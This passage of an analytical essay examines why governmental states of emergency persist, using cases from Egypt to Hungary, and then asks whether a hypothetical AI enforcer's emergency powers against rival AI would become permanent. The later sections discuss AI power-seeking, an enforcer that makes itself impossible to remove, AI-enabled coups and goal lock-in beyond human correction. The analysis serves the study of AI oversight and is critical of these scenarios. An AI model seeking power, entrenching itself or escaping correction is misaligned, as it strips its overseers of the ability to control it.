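| Egypt, 1981–2012 | The president | The president, with the consent of a parliament his party controlled | Terrorism, later also drug crime | A counterterrorism law that Mubarak promised but never passed |
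| Israel, since 1948 | The Knesset | The Knesset, usually every year; refusing would disable other laws | War and armed attack | None named; in practice, new laws to replace those that depend on it |
| United States, since 1979 | The president | The president, by published notice; Congress can rarely override a veto | Mostly foreign governments, armed groups and crime | Rarely named |
| France, 2015–2017, and Britain, 1974–2000 | The French government; the British Parliament, by temporary acts | Both parliaments, which sometimes dropped a power | Terrorism | None named; permanent laws replaced temporary ones |
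| El Salvador, since 2022 | The legislature | The legislature, every month, with almost no opposition | Gangs | Officials have suggested several, none of them measurable |

The cases differ most in how much they have harmed people, and an emergency's length is a poor guide to that harm. El Salvador has imprisoned tens of thousands of people under an emergency that is four years old. Most American emergencies involve no detentions, though the one over Iran is 47 years old.

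An American president can renew an emergency alone, but the other governments needed parliament's agreement. The French, British and Salvadoran parliaments each dropped an emergency power, though no parliament in the table rejected a request to continue the emergency itself.

The threats also vary, from the gang killings of March 2022 to the conduct of officials in Belarus. A real threat does not explain how long an emergency lasts. France ended its emergency while it still expected attacks, and the United States has kept one over Iraq more than two decades after the fall of Saddam Hussein.

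### Why renewing is easier than ending

The simplest reason emergencies last is that they are easy to renew. An American president renews one by publishing a short notice, and Salvadoran legislators skip the committee stage. Egypt's emergency lapsed in 2012 only after a new constitution had required a referendum for renewal. Such obstacles are becoming more common. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that about 19 per cent of constitutions in 1979 set a time limit and required the legislature's consent to any extension. By 2017 the share had risen to 36 per cent.

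Politicians also have more to fear from ending an emergency than from renewing it. If an attack follows, voters can blame whoever let the powers lapse. After the Nice attack, the French government dropped its plan to end the emergency. Needless renewal is much less risky for politicians because the people it harms are often few or unpopular. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, notes that after the pandemic, some people called it irresponsible even to dismantle the data systems built to respond to it.

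Declaring an emergency can also win a leader political credit. Ian Zuckerman, writing for Public Seminar in 2019, called Trump's border emergency "emergency theater". He noted that the administration had spent only 6 per cent of the $1.7 billion Congress had already approved for barriers.

Laws and agencies come to depend on the emergency declaration. Israel's ministries have spent decades trying to detach statutes from the country's declaration. Mamulashvili describes how agencies build new powers into their budgets and daily routines, and how officials start defending those powers as efficient instead of necessary. Hungary provides the best evidence that this dependence develops even without a leader who wants to keep the powers. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had ruled by emergency decree for years when Péter Magyar defeated him in April 2026. According to Telex's *After six years, special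 legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until 31 May because at least 160 decrees still depended on it.

Threats such as terrorism, organised crime and cyberattacks have no clear end, and constitutions increasingly allow for such dangers. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the share of emergency constitutions naming "general danger" as a ground rose from 17 per cent in 1950 to 26 per cent in 2017. The share naming internal security rose from 32 to 39 per cent.

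Finally, the people who hold the powers usually judge whether they are still needed. By 2017, 81 per cent of constitutions with emergency provisions let the head of state declare an emergency, up from 59 per cent in 1950. Just over half of the constitutions with such provisions required someone else to approve the declaration, and approval means little if the same party controls both institutions. Hungary's constitution came to require parliament's authorisation before the government could override statutes by decree. eucrim's *Hungary* (2026) reports that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee objected that this did not restrain a government with a two-thirds majority. Judges could provide an outside check, but Turkut argues on Verfassungsblog that national courts have traditionally deferred to the executive on security.

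### When renewal looks rational

Even a government that weighs costs and benefits honestly might renew an emergency for decades. Suppose that in any year the powers have a chance *p* of preventing a disaster, that the disaster would do harm of size *L*, and that keeping the powers costs *C* in wrongful arrests, lost liberty and money. Renewal is then worthwhile as long as

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 1, the government should renew whenever *p* exceeds 1 per cent. If the threat shrinks and *p* falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the benefit of renewing falls by nine-tenths, but under this rule the government should still renew.

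In this formula, *p* is the chance that the powers prevent a disaster that ordinary law would not have prevented. It is easily confused with the chance of a disaster, but can be far lower. If an attack is 10 per cent likely and the emergency powers would stop one such attack in twenty, *p* is only 0.5 per cent and the emergency should end.

Governments can also underestimate *C*, because ministers seldom bear the cost. A minister who counts only a tenth of it would keep renewing until *p* fell below 0.1 per cent. The formula also omits slow political damage. If each extra year carries a 1 per cent chance of harming democracy as badly as the disaster would harm the country, the yearly cost doubles to 2, and renewal makes sense only when *p* is above 2 per cent.

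### Why quiet may teach nothing

A government also has to estimate *p*, and the emergency itself can make this very difficult. If the powers suppress every attack, the year will be quiet whether or not the threat remains, so a quiet year is no evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the threat remained should still think so after ten quiet years. If that estimate was enough to justify renewing the emergency in the first year, it will still be enough in the tenth.

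Emergency powers never stop every attack, so quiet years are some evidence that the threat has gone, but that evidence builds slowly. Suppose that a surviving threat would cause an attack in half of all years under ordinary law, and that the powers stop four out of five attacks. An attack would then get through about once in ten years, and ten quiet years should lower the estimated chance that the threat survives from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. Under ordinary law, three quiet years would lower it from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent.

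A government would therefore learn much faster whether the threat is real by lifting the powers, but people could die if it is. It can get some evidence at less risk by watching for failed plots and recruitment, or by restoring ordinary law in stages.

The model assumes a quiet country, but Israel and Egypt were often not quiet, and their governments cited continuing attacks as a reason to renew their states of emergency. If a government would renew whether or not there had been violence, its decision does not really depend on the level of violence.

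### The ratchet and its critics

The ratchet theory holds that government powers grow in each crisis and never return fully to their earlier level. The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case for it in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to Econlib's summary of the book, the US federal government grew mainly through the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War, taxing, spending and regulating more in each crisis. Much of the added power later receded, but never all of it. According to the Independent Institute, Higgs also gives ideology a role, because repeated crises wore down traditional barriers to the growth of government.

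Higgs was explaining the size of government, which is a loose guide to emergency powers, and the evidence on size is also mixed. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, according to an Independent Institute essay on the book. The US population more than doubled, so federal employment per person fell. State and local employment grew much faster than federal employment.

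The American law professors Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet theory in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets powers rise but stops them from falling. They also doubt that rational people would keep consenting to emergency measures if they knew the measures would never be withdrawn. They think technology and population change explain the long-run growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. Individual rights have expanded too, which a simple ratchet would not predict.

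In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), Posner and Vermeule argue that emergencies can bring lasting improvements. The American Civil War led to the emancipation of slaves, the Depression to social security, and the Second World War drew women into industrial work. Politicians may exploit a crisis, but Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think that politicians' motives are worse in emergencies than in normal times.

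Their point about motives is fair, but the examples weaken their first objection. If a crisis can break a political deadlock and leave an arrangement that survives for generations, some mechanism must make the results of emergencies last. They could answer that social security survived because people valued it. A surveillance power might survive for the same reason, or because an agency depends on it and no politician wants the blame for repeal, and its persistence alone does not show which explanation is right.

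Outlasting a crisis does not show that a power is excessive. The September 2001 attacks revealed that hijackers were willing to die, so tighter airport security still made sense after the immediate crisis had passed. Vermeule (2008) usefully asks whether executives receive more authority in an emergency than rational legislators would give them.

Britain's time limit on detaining terrorist suspects fits the ratchet almost exactly, since it rose and then fell only part of the way back. But Britain's exclusion orders and the last temporary provisions of the Patriot Act disappeared altogether. The ratchet is best understood as a tendency that affects some powers much more than others, and the mechanisms that favour renewal help explain which powers last.

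### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent. Both figures are relative increases, so if a democracy normally had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent.

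Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) compares records of declared emergencies with democracy ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which relies on more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings show 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The comparison accounts for other influences, including economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, 86 per cent of the democracies eventually collapsed.

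The study shows a strong association, but it cannot establish how much of the decline the emergencies caused. A coup attempt or mass unrest can lead to an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as part of the plan. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge part of this problem in the 2019 version by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse. The study also relies on expert ratings, and an expert may lower a country's score partly because it has declared an emergency. The main result compares having an emergency with not having one, so it does not show whether a twenty-year emergency is more dangerous than a short one.

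Case studies give a better idea of how the damage might occur. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. During Turkey's emergency of 2016 to 2018, the government purged the judiciary, closed media outlets and won a referendum on a presidential constitution. But the researchers chose countries where democracy had declined, so the study cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline. They accept that many democracies have survived emergencies intact.

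*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to weaken democracy through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or more populist politics than through emergency powers. This may understate the importance of emergency powers, because an emergency can help to build that apparatus.

### Whether constitutional rules help

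Bjørnskov and Voigt's chapter compares the emergency provisions of 351 current and former constitutions. Their index runs from 0 for the tightest limits on the executive to 1 for no effective limits. It combines six features:

- who can declare an emergency
- who must approve it
- which events justify it
- whether the government can dissolve parliament
- whether it can suspend rights
- whether it can censor the media or seize property

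Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so a country's emergency provisions are a poor indicator of how free it is. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, one of the highest figures cited. Only seventeen countries have ever discarded such provisions, and all but Austria have since restored them.

The index describes the text of constitutions, which governments may ignore. In Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali's *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, about one in seven emergency declarations (115 of 853) were unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own rules, and political turmoil led to more violations than natural disasters did. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of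 law and where constitutions gave governments more freedom. The second finding is evidence against one possible explanation for the pattern, that governments facing more rules have more rules to break.

Natural disasters allow a better test of cause and effect, because governments can't create them as a pretext for gaining power. Data from up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 show that disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers, even after allowing for how many people each disaster affected. This counts against the idea that stronger powers save lives. But the relationship was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves had caused the deaths, the relationship should have been stronger where governments could use them. Some other feature of these countries may explain both their constitutions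 and their death tolls.

### What has ended emergencies

Emergencies most often end when the executive decides to end them. American presidents revoked most of the national emergencies that are no longer in force, and Sisi ended Egypt's in 2021. Leaders find this easiest when they no longer need the declaration, because the crisis has passed or another law gives them similar powers.

Mass protest can force a government to end a state of emergency without giving up the powers that came with it. Syria's emergency began when the Ba'ath Party seized power in March 1963. President Bashar al-Assad lifted it on 21 April 2011, about five weeks into an uprising, and his security forces shot dead dozens of protesters the next day. In 2012 his government passed a new counterterrorism law and set up a special court to apply it. Egypt's revolution removed the president, but the generals who replaced him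 kept the emergency in force for more than a year.

An election ended India's emergency. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had declared it in June 1975, jailed opponents and changed the constitution to limit judicial review of emergency declarations. She called an election in early 1977, apparently expecting to win, and her government lifted the emergency as soon as she lost. The new government, many of whose ministers had been her prisoners, restored judicial review and narrowed the grounds for declaring another emergency. This is one of the most complete endings on record, but it depended on a leader who held a reasonably free vote and accepted the result. Elections can also strengthen an emergency, as they have so far in El Salvador.

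**Courts.** Judges more often strike down a particular power than the emergency itself, as they did with Britain's detention scheme and the American tariffs. Israeli and Egyptian judges refused to end their countries' declarations. Colombia is an exception, because its Constitutional Court automatically reviews every declaration. In 2010 the court struck down an emergency that President Álvaro Uribe had declared over the health system.

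**Legislatures.** South Korea's National Assembly ended an emergency within hours. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Members got inside and voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, and the constitution required him to comply. The Israel Democracy Institute also credits crowds of protesters, parliamentary staff and hesitation among the security forces. According to The Recursive's *Why Emergency Powers Are Democracy’s Stress Test*, courts later ruled the declaration an abuse of power. Unlike the US Congress, the Korean parliament did not need the president's consent, and it voted before any agency or statute could come to depend on martial law.

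Sri Lanka was under emergency rule for most of the years from 1983 to 2011, during its war with the separatist Tamil Tigers. Parliament had to approve each monthly extension, and it kept doing so for more than two years after the army won the war in May 2009. President Mahinda Rajapaksa let the emergency lapse in August 2011. His government then issued new regulations under the Prevention of Terrorism Act, which let it keep holding suspects. Parliament had passed that act in 1979 as a three-year measure and made it permanent in 1982.

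### Hungary after Orbán

Hungary's recent experience combines an election, a lapse and a transfer into ordinary law. Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" over COVID-19 in March 2020. A minister predicted that it would end "sooner than in most European countries", according to Telex. In May 2022 the government declared another over the war in neighbouring Ukraine and issued more than 170 decrees under it. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) complained that some were unrelated to the war and that the government had used its powers to take disputes away from the courts.

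Hungary's wartime emergency ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Orbán lost the election. "We are returning to normality," Magyar wrote (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*). He had asked for an extension but did not get it. Instead, according to Daily News Hungary, parliament passed a law on 9 May that turned emergency decrees into legislation.

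Much of what it kept was fairly mundane, such as a pause in loan payments for farmers hit by drought, frost or swine fever. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) also lists simplified administrative procedures and rules on energy supplies. These measures are much less troubling than detention powers, and some have end dates. They also show how much the government had come to use a wartime emergency for ordinary administration.

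Orbán's government introduced a separate emergency over migration in 2016. The new government has extended it until 31 December 2026, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) finds that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

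## Whether the threat of rival AI would make an AI enforcer's emergency permanent

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system with authority to uphold a minimal set of rules among people with different values. The rules might forbid war, murder and weapons that could kill millions, and leave everything else to human governments. The enforcer would normally work within limits, such as needing a specific reason to search a laboratory. An emergency clause in its mandate would let it exceed those limits when survival was at stake, much as a declaration of emergency does for a government.

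The clause would matter most if the enforcer faced a rival AI that could defeat it or overturn the rules it upholds. If the mere possibility of such a rival justified exceptional powers, the enforcer might never give them up, and people would have fewer ways to force it to than they have with a government.

### Proposals close to an AI enforcer

Nobody has built an AI enforcer, but several writers have described something similar. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", which could be a world government, a dictatorship or a dominant AI. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A singleton could take extreme measures against its rivals at any time, without needing an emergency as a government normally does.

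Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a reason for concentrating that much power. The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. The police would have to stop every one of them before they acted. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny.

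His most extreme illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what each wearer is doing and send anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's income. States might also imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

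Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and keep most of it unused, because a new danger might leave only hours or days to react. This is the closest his paper comes to an emergency clause. He admits that it risks "turnkey totalitarianism". On his account, a vulnerability closes when people find an affordable defence against the technology or lose the ability to make it. If neither happens, the vulnerability and the reason for using the system are both permanent.

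In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI Nanny somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to build something better. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity, and it would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand.

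The Nanny's mandate requires it to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. But the Nanny must also prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. A more intelligent AI under construction would be such a technology, so the Nanny would have to decide whether that AI was its successor or a rival. The deadline also exists only as one of the Nanny's own goals, and nobody else would have the power to enforce it.

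Other versions have no deadline. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel considered a Nanny that would delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence, and one that would prevent it for ever. The *Nanny AI* reference page on the online forum LessWrong likewise allows for a delay that ends at a set time, on set conditions or never.

### The argument for permanence

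The argument that an AI enforcer's emergency would never end has four premises:

1. The emergency clause applies for as long as a rival AI is possible.
2. The means of building a rival do not disappear.
3. The enforcer judges the threat on evidence that others cannot check.
4. The possible loss is so large that almost any probability of it favours renewal.

If all four are true, no event would end the emergency. The first two would be enough if the enforcer applied the clause literally. If the other two are also true, a more flexible clause might not help, because outsiders could not show that the danger had passed and the enforcer would have little reason to reach that conclusion itself.

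The people who write the clause choose whether it covers merely possible rivals. They could require evidence that someone was building a rival, and the emergency could then end when that project did. But a group that has trained an AI can quickly copy it to other computers, so a clause that required proof might take effect too late. Wording that also covers possible rivals is safer against them but much more dangerous in other ways.

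#### Evidence that others cannot check

Secrecy would be hard to avoid. In Bostrom's imagined history, the physicist who discovers the easy bomb cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Similarly, an enforcer that explained how a small group could build a rival would also be telling people how to do it. Bostrom also notes the opposing worry that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it justifies drastic measures with secret information. The American magazine *The Progressive* acted on a similar belief in the late 1970s when it published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government.

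The enforcer's greater intelligence would make it even harder to check. Goertzel compares the Nanny's supervision of human inventors to a person watching over a room full of chimpanzees. He means to reassure readers that no one could build a rival unnoticed, but if the comparison holds, humans could not audit the Nanny, whereas French judges could at least read the interior ministry's unsigned notes.

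The premise still overstates the problem. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors could measure both without learning any secrets. They would find it much harder to check a claim that some new method had made a small, ordinary computer dangerous.

#### Whether a huge loss always favours renewal

Under the rule *p* × *L* > *C*, a large enough loss justifies renewal even if the powers are very unlikely to prevent it. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, as the devastation of civilisation. Even if the emergency powers did harm equal to a million deaths every year, the enforcer should renew them to prevent a loss of that size if *p* were above one in 1,200. If the rival might kill everyone, the threshold would fall to about one in 8,000, and it would fall much further if the enforcer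 also counted future generations.

An argument that works for almost any probability also works for almost any threat, including many that nobody takes seriously. It also leaves out the chance that the emergency itself ends in disaster. An enforcer with faulty goals might use its powers to make itself impossible to remove. If *q* is the yearly chance of a loss that large from keeping the powers, renewal is worthwhile only if

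*p* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *L*

When *L* is enormous, *C* hardly matters and the rule reduces to whether *p* is greater than *q*. If each year the powers have a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.2 per cent chance of causing one, the enforcer should give them up, however large the loss. Bostrom himself counts a permanently blighted future, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe, and warns that if the wrong ideology captured a world government it "could be game over for political progress".

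The size of the loss therefore does not by itself justify renewal. It may still lead to renewal in practice, because the enforcer would have to estimate *q*, the chance that it is itself the danger, and a system with faulty goals would have trouble noticing the fault.

### How fast the means of building a rival might spread

People can't easily forget a technology, and Bostrom points out that even lost knowledge would return when research resumed. AI may be harder to contain than most inventions because the computing needed to train a system of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. If it falls threefold a year, a system that at first took 24,300 chips to train would take only 100 chips five years later, with a training run of the same length.

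Threefold is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to fourteen months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that much of the gain appears only when developers train very large models. The improvements that also help small models totaled less than 100-fold over the same period, against 22,000-fold in the earlier study. Anyone building a rival in secret would probably have to work on a small scale, so the slower rate may be the relevant one.

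The table shows what these rates imply. The last column covers the case where the enforcer limits every unlicensed project to a thousandth of the computing power that a rival needs today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Fall over five years | Years until an unlicensed project could build a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | At most 1.5-fold | At most 8-fold | At least 16 |
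| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 20-fold | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 180-fold | 7 |
| Threefold example | 3-fold | 243-fold | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 4,100-fold | 4 |

Estimates of the five-year fall range from a factor of under ten to several thousand, so the figure of 243 is very uncertain. Both studies cover models only up to 2023. Developers have since made large gains in other ways, such as by training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be higher. The fall cannot continue forever, because every task needs some minimum amount of computing.

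Limits on hardware would slow the spread of rival AI. If the computing needed to build a given system falls threefold every year, it falls 243-fold in five years. If each dollar also buys 35 per cent more computing every year, the money needed falls about 1,090-fold. An enforcer that controlled chip production could prevent that extra fall. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so the enforcer could register each chip, and those already in private hands would gradually wear out. But at a threefold yearly fall, making the limit ten times stricter would delay rivals by only about two more years. A hardware limit could keep rivals out permanently only if the minimum computing needed for a rival exceeded what people were allowed to own. Nobody knows that minimum, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that it could be low.

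The calculation also assumes that a rival needs only a fixed level of ability, but to defeat the enforcer it would have to match the enforcer's current ability. If the enforcer adopted every improvement that its rivals could use, an AI as strong as last year's enforcer would be no great threat. Goertzel's Nanny could not do this freely, because he gives it a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. This restriction makes the Nanny more predictable but lets others catch up. An enforcer that kept improving would keep its lead, but people would find it harder to understand and control.

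An enforcer's lead is less useful against a rival that can overturn the rules without matching it, as an AI might by helping someone release a deadly virus. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to attacks by individuals and small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, this kind of rival is a weaker reason for keeping emergency powers. The knowledge needed to build a rival will probably not disappear, but it is much less certain that the means to build one will come within everyone's reach.

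### Objections and replies

#### Ordinary powers might be enough

A danger can last for ever without being an emergency. States have known how to build nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and most of them accept regular inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, fit seals and cameras, and visit plants under standing agreements, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom partly credits to treaties and efforts against proliferation. An AI enforcer could similarly license data centres and inspect chips under fixed rules, with a right of appeal.

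Nuclear inspection works fairly well because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Even so, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States uses emergency powers alongside inspections. The Brennan Center's list of national emergencies includes one over weapons of mass destruction, declared in November 1994 and still in force in June 2026.

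AI resembles nuclear technology as long as building a rival takes thousands of advanced chips. If a few ordinary computers were enough, the enforcer would have to inspect homes and offices, and its routine powers would begin to look like Bostrom's Panopticon. The objection therefore shows that the emergency need not be permanent, because the enforcer's makers could write inspection into its ordinary mandate, but it does not show that the powers would stay mild. As with the French law of 2017, the makers would at least have to defend each power as a lasting one.

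#### An AI need not share a ruler's motives

Goertzel responds to the fear of a machine dictator by arguing that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a law of intelligent systems. An AI enforcer would have no election to win, no opponents it wanted in prison, and no fear that voters would blame it for the next attack if it let an emergency lapse. If it were well designed, it might also report honestly that a threat had passed.

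Even if all of this is true, none of the argument's premises depends on ambition. An enforcer that cared only about saving lives, but didn't count the risk it posed, would calculate every year that it should renew the emergency. Governments can also prolong emergencies without wanting more power, as Magyar's request in Hungary showed.

An AI might seek power for another reason. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Goertzel answers that the argument applies to an AI competing with others of similar strength. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless somebody got past its defences and built one. But the emergency clause is meant for exactly that situation. By Goertzel's reasoning, an enforcer would be most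 likely to seek more power when the clause allowed it to.

Good motives would also be hard to guarantee. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a "friendly" AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to make. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, people who could build a trustworthy enforcer would almost be able to build its successor, and would have little need for a long emergency.

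#### A secure enforcer might remove the threat

An enforcer might become so strong that no other system could defeat it. It would then have no rival in the sense the clause requires, and the emergency would end under its own terms.

Whether the emergency would become permanent depends on what keeps the enforcer safe. If someone invented a defence that worked by itself, such as protection that no AI could break, the enforcer could give up its emergency powers and remain safe. But if it were safe only because it watched every data centre and seized unlicensed chips, ending the emergency would bring the threat back. Bukele similarly argues that ending El Salvador's state of emergency would bring back the gangs.

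The enforcer could test whether the threat remained by lifting some of its controls, but a single mistake might let a rival escape and copy itself, perhaps irreversibly. A cautious enforcer would therefore have good reason to avoid the only test that could show it was no longer needed.

The enforcer might also grow strong enough to suppress any rival under its ordinary mandate. The emergency could then end without changing much, as Egypt's did in 2021.

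#### Several powers might deter one another

There may be no single enforcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain control through a dominant AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They combine deterrence with measures to keep advanced chips and AI systems away from terrorists.

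Deterrence would remove one of the worst features of an AI enforcer, because no system would be the only judge of its own case. If a state exaggerated a threat, other states would have their own intelligence services and reasons to doubt the claim.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage would be less useful for ending emergencies. Each state would have to watch its rivals constantly and stay ready to attack them at short notice, and governments have often used such conditions to justify exceptional powers. Truman's emergency of 1950 outlasted the Korean War by 25 years, during a period of nuclear deterrence. Bostrom observes that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament in decades of trying, although both accepted that the danger was real. Sabotage also requires a target large enough to find, so a steep fall in the computing needed to build a rival AI would weaken deterrence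 as well as inspection. Several permanent national emergencies might replace one global emergency, though people in some countries could still vote to end theirs.

### Which endings would be missing

Most of the ways emergencies have ended, such as the election in India and the soldiers' hesitation in South Korea, depended on the government needing other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need human support to seize power. An AI enforcer with its own robots would not need human support to stay in power either. Crowds could still protest, but they could not persuade the robots to change sides unless the enforcer's makers had designed the robots to respond to such appeals.

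Courts and parliaments could have a formal right to end the emergency, and that right would work if the enforcer's goals included obeying them. But if the enforcer came to believe that obeying them would let a rival destroy everyone, no other force could compel it to obey.

Many exceptional regimes have also ended because their rulers grew old and their successors wanted different things. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could remove this limit. They conclude that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Computers can store many copies of an AI's goals and compare them to correct errors, whereas human institutions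 have to raise and persuade each new generation. If a disaster destroyed one site, copies elsewhere could continue.

Foreign armies ended the Nazi emergency, but no foreign state would be strong enough to end a global enforcer's. A rival AI could defeat the enforcer, which is what the clause exists to prevent.

The enforcer could still end the emergency voluntarily, as executives often have. But there would be almost no other way for it to end, so how long it lasted would depend mostly on how the enforcer judged the threat.

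Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such lasting institutions are feasible, not that they are likely. In their main scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Their conclusion also applies to time limits, because a system that preserved its goals exactly would preserve an end date among them, whereas Sulla and Caesar could abandon Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships. An AI might keep to a limit in its mandate more faithfully than any government has, but if people had chosen the limit badly, they might have no chance to correct it.

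### The American emergency over rivals' technology

The United States already has a national emergency over rival states' progress in AI and other technologies. President Biden declared it on 9 August 2023 in Executive Order 14105, under the same law used for sanctions. The order told the Treasury to regulate American investment in semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI in "countries of concern", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Executive Order Seeks to Regulate Certain Outbound Investments*. The only country the order named was China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but more countries could be added.

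Biden renewed the emergency in a Federal Register notice in August 2024, and Trump did the same in August 2025 and on 3 August 2026. The latest notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), attributes the threat to the "comprehensive, long-term strategies" of countries that could exploit American investment to improve their military and surveillance abilities. It mentions no event that would end the emergency. Even if those strategies change, the countries will keep the knowledge they have already gained, so this emergency has some of the open-endedness of the AI enforcer's.

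The order is otherwise a limited precedent. It concerns rival states, not rival AI systems, and restricts where Americans may invest. It does not allow the government to detain anyone or search a laboratory. A court can decide whether the rules go beyond the statute, and any later president can end the emergency with a signature.

In December 2025 Congress also put a similar programme into ordinary law. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, passed as part of the annual defence act, covers more countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write new rules. The August 2026 renewal may therefore have been meant to keep the existing rules in force until then. That would not explain any renewals of the emergency after the new rules take effect.

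Under the existing rules, too, a fixed limit loses its effect as AI takes less computing to build. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned American investment in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and investors must report deals involving systems above 10²³. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in January 2025 would take fewer than 10²³ by the spring of 2029. Investors would then no longer have to report deals involving it unless another part of the rules applied, such as the one on military uses. To keep covering systems with the same abilities, the Treasury would have to lower the limits repeatedly and regulate more and more developers, even if the threat had not grown.

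## Rules for ending an emergency and whether they could bind an AI enforcer

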